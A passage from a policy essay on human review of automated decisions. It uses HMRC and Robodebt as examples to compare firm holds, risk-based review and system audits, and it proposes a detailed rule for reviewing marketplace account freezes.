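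The fine should fall on the organisation. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, many employees processed notices without proper review because their managers set volume targets. Punishing those employees would have left the targets in place.

### Firm holds, risk-based review or no case review?

Supporters of firm holds think discretionary holds always erode, because people complain about delays but don't see the errors they prevent. HMRC's staff decided to drop the upfront payroll check at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment or senior approval. A law requiring the check before every suspension would have prevented this.

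Critics reply that legislatures yield to the same pressure, as Seattle's council did, and that reviewers who see mostly sound cases soon stop checking carefully. The disability reviews are evidence against the most pessimistic version of this reply, because the 50% minimum has covered both main disability benefits since 2008 and the agency still meets it.

Supporters of risk-based review think that a uniform delay encourages exemptions that weaken it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a guide for American state lawmakers, warns against "one size fits all" rules. It notes that one state bill defined automated decisions so broadly that it would probably have covered software that counts cars to close motorway lanes. If a law delayed such decisions, even its supporters would want exemptions.

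The difficulty is that the organisation judging the risk is usually the one that wants to move quickly. HMRC considered its child benefit enquiries risk-based and predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants. It then stopped payments to thousands of them.

A third group would stop reviewing individual cases and spend the money on testing and auditing the whole system. Green takes part of this position by demanding evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm. This group can point out that reviewers miss many errors and can't see a pattern of bias by looking at one case at a time, whereas correcting the software improves every later decision.

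However, test results apply only to the system tested. HMRC's pilot ran for ten months and did well. The full programme then used travel data from the previous five years instead of one, and HMRC noticed the change only after the launch. Regular audits would catch such changes sooner, but they can't help a person whose payment has already stopped.

Whether risk-based review or a hold without exceptions is better depends largely on whether anyone measures the errors among exempt decisions. If someone does, risk-based review is better because it sends reviewers to the cases that need them. If no one does, nobody can tell whether an exemption is sensible or just convenient, so a hold without exceptions is safer even though it delays more decisions. Audits are useful either way, but where a mistake is irreversible, I would still want a person to look at the case first.

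### A rule for suspending accounts

Suppose a government wants a rule for online marketplaces whose software suspends sellers for suspected fraud. A fraudulent seller can cheat dozens of buyers in an afternoon, but an honest one may depend on the account for a living.

| Part of the rule | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any block on selling that follows a software alert, even if an employee confirms it | The company can't escape the rule by calling its software decision support |
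| Interim step | The software may freeze sales and withdrawals immediately | This stops a fraud and is easy to reverse |
| Time | A trained reviewer decides within four hours, day or night | The reviewer can check orders and messages, and an honest seller loses less than a day |
| Default | The account reopens, but money from the suspicious orders stays on hold for two more days | The company chooses how many reviewers to employ, and a fraudster gains little by running out the clock |
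| Permanent closure | A second reviewer decides, after the seller has had seven days to reply | Closure can destroy a business |
| Exemptions | Court orders and freezes that the seller requests; other classes end after six months unless a random sample supports renewal, and may never exceed 20% of freezes | Exemptions can't accumulate unnoticed |
| Override | A named manager may extend a freeze once, by 24 hours, if the goods could injure someone | Real emergencies are rare enough to justify a written reason each time |
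| Reporting | Public quarterly figures for coverage, expired freezes, overrides, the full range of review times, planted errors found and errors among exempt cases | A company can't improve one figure by quietly worsening another |
| Compensation | Automatic payment to every seller whom the company wrongly froze | The company bears the cost of its mistakes |

The compensation has to be automatic because few people claim it. HMRC offered payments to claimants who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 had paid 51 people a total of £3,200.

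A marketplace that froze 600 accounts a day and needed 15 minutes for each review would have to keep about eight reviewers on duty around the clock, or 32 shifts a day with six productive hours per shift. On an average day, a case would wait only about four minutes. If the number of freezes doubled, the queue would grow by 18 cases an hour, and new cases would start to miss the deadline after about seven hours, which would give the company time to call in more staff. If freezes still expired often, that would appear in the public figures.

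An exemption might cover accounts less than a day old that have never sold anything, since a mistaken freeze does their owners little harm. The company could renew it only if reviewers examined 1,000 exempt freezes and found no more than four errors, which would be good evidence that the true error rate was below 1%. At the 20% limit, the company would make about 22,000 exempt freezes in six months. Reviewing 1,000 of them over that period would take less than an hour and a half of reviewers' time a day.

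The rule would still hurt some honest sellers. Four hours is a long time on the busiest shopping day of the year, and compensation may not cover the loss of a customer who never comes back. The rule would also let some fraudsters reopen their accounts after a slow review, though without the money from the flagged orders. After a year, a regulator could use the published review times to see how long careful reviewers need and adjust the four-hour limit.
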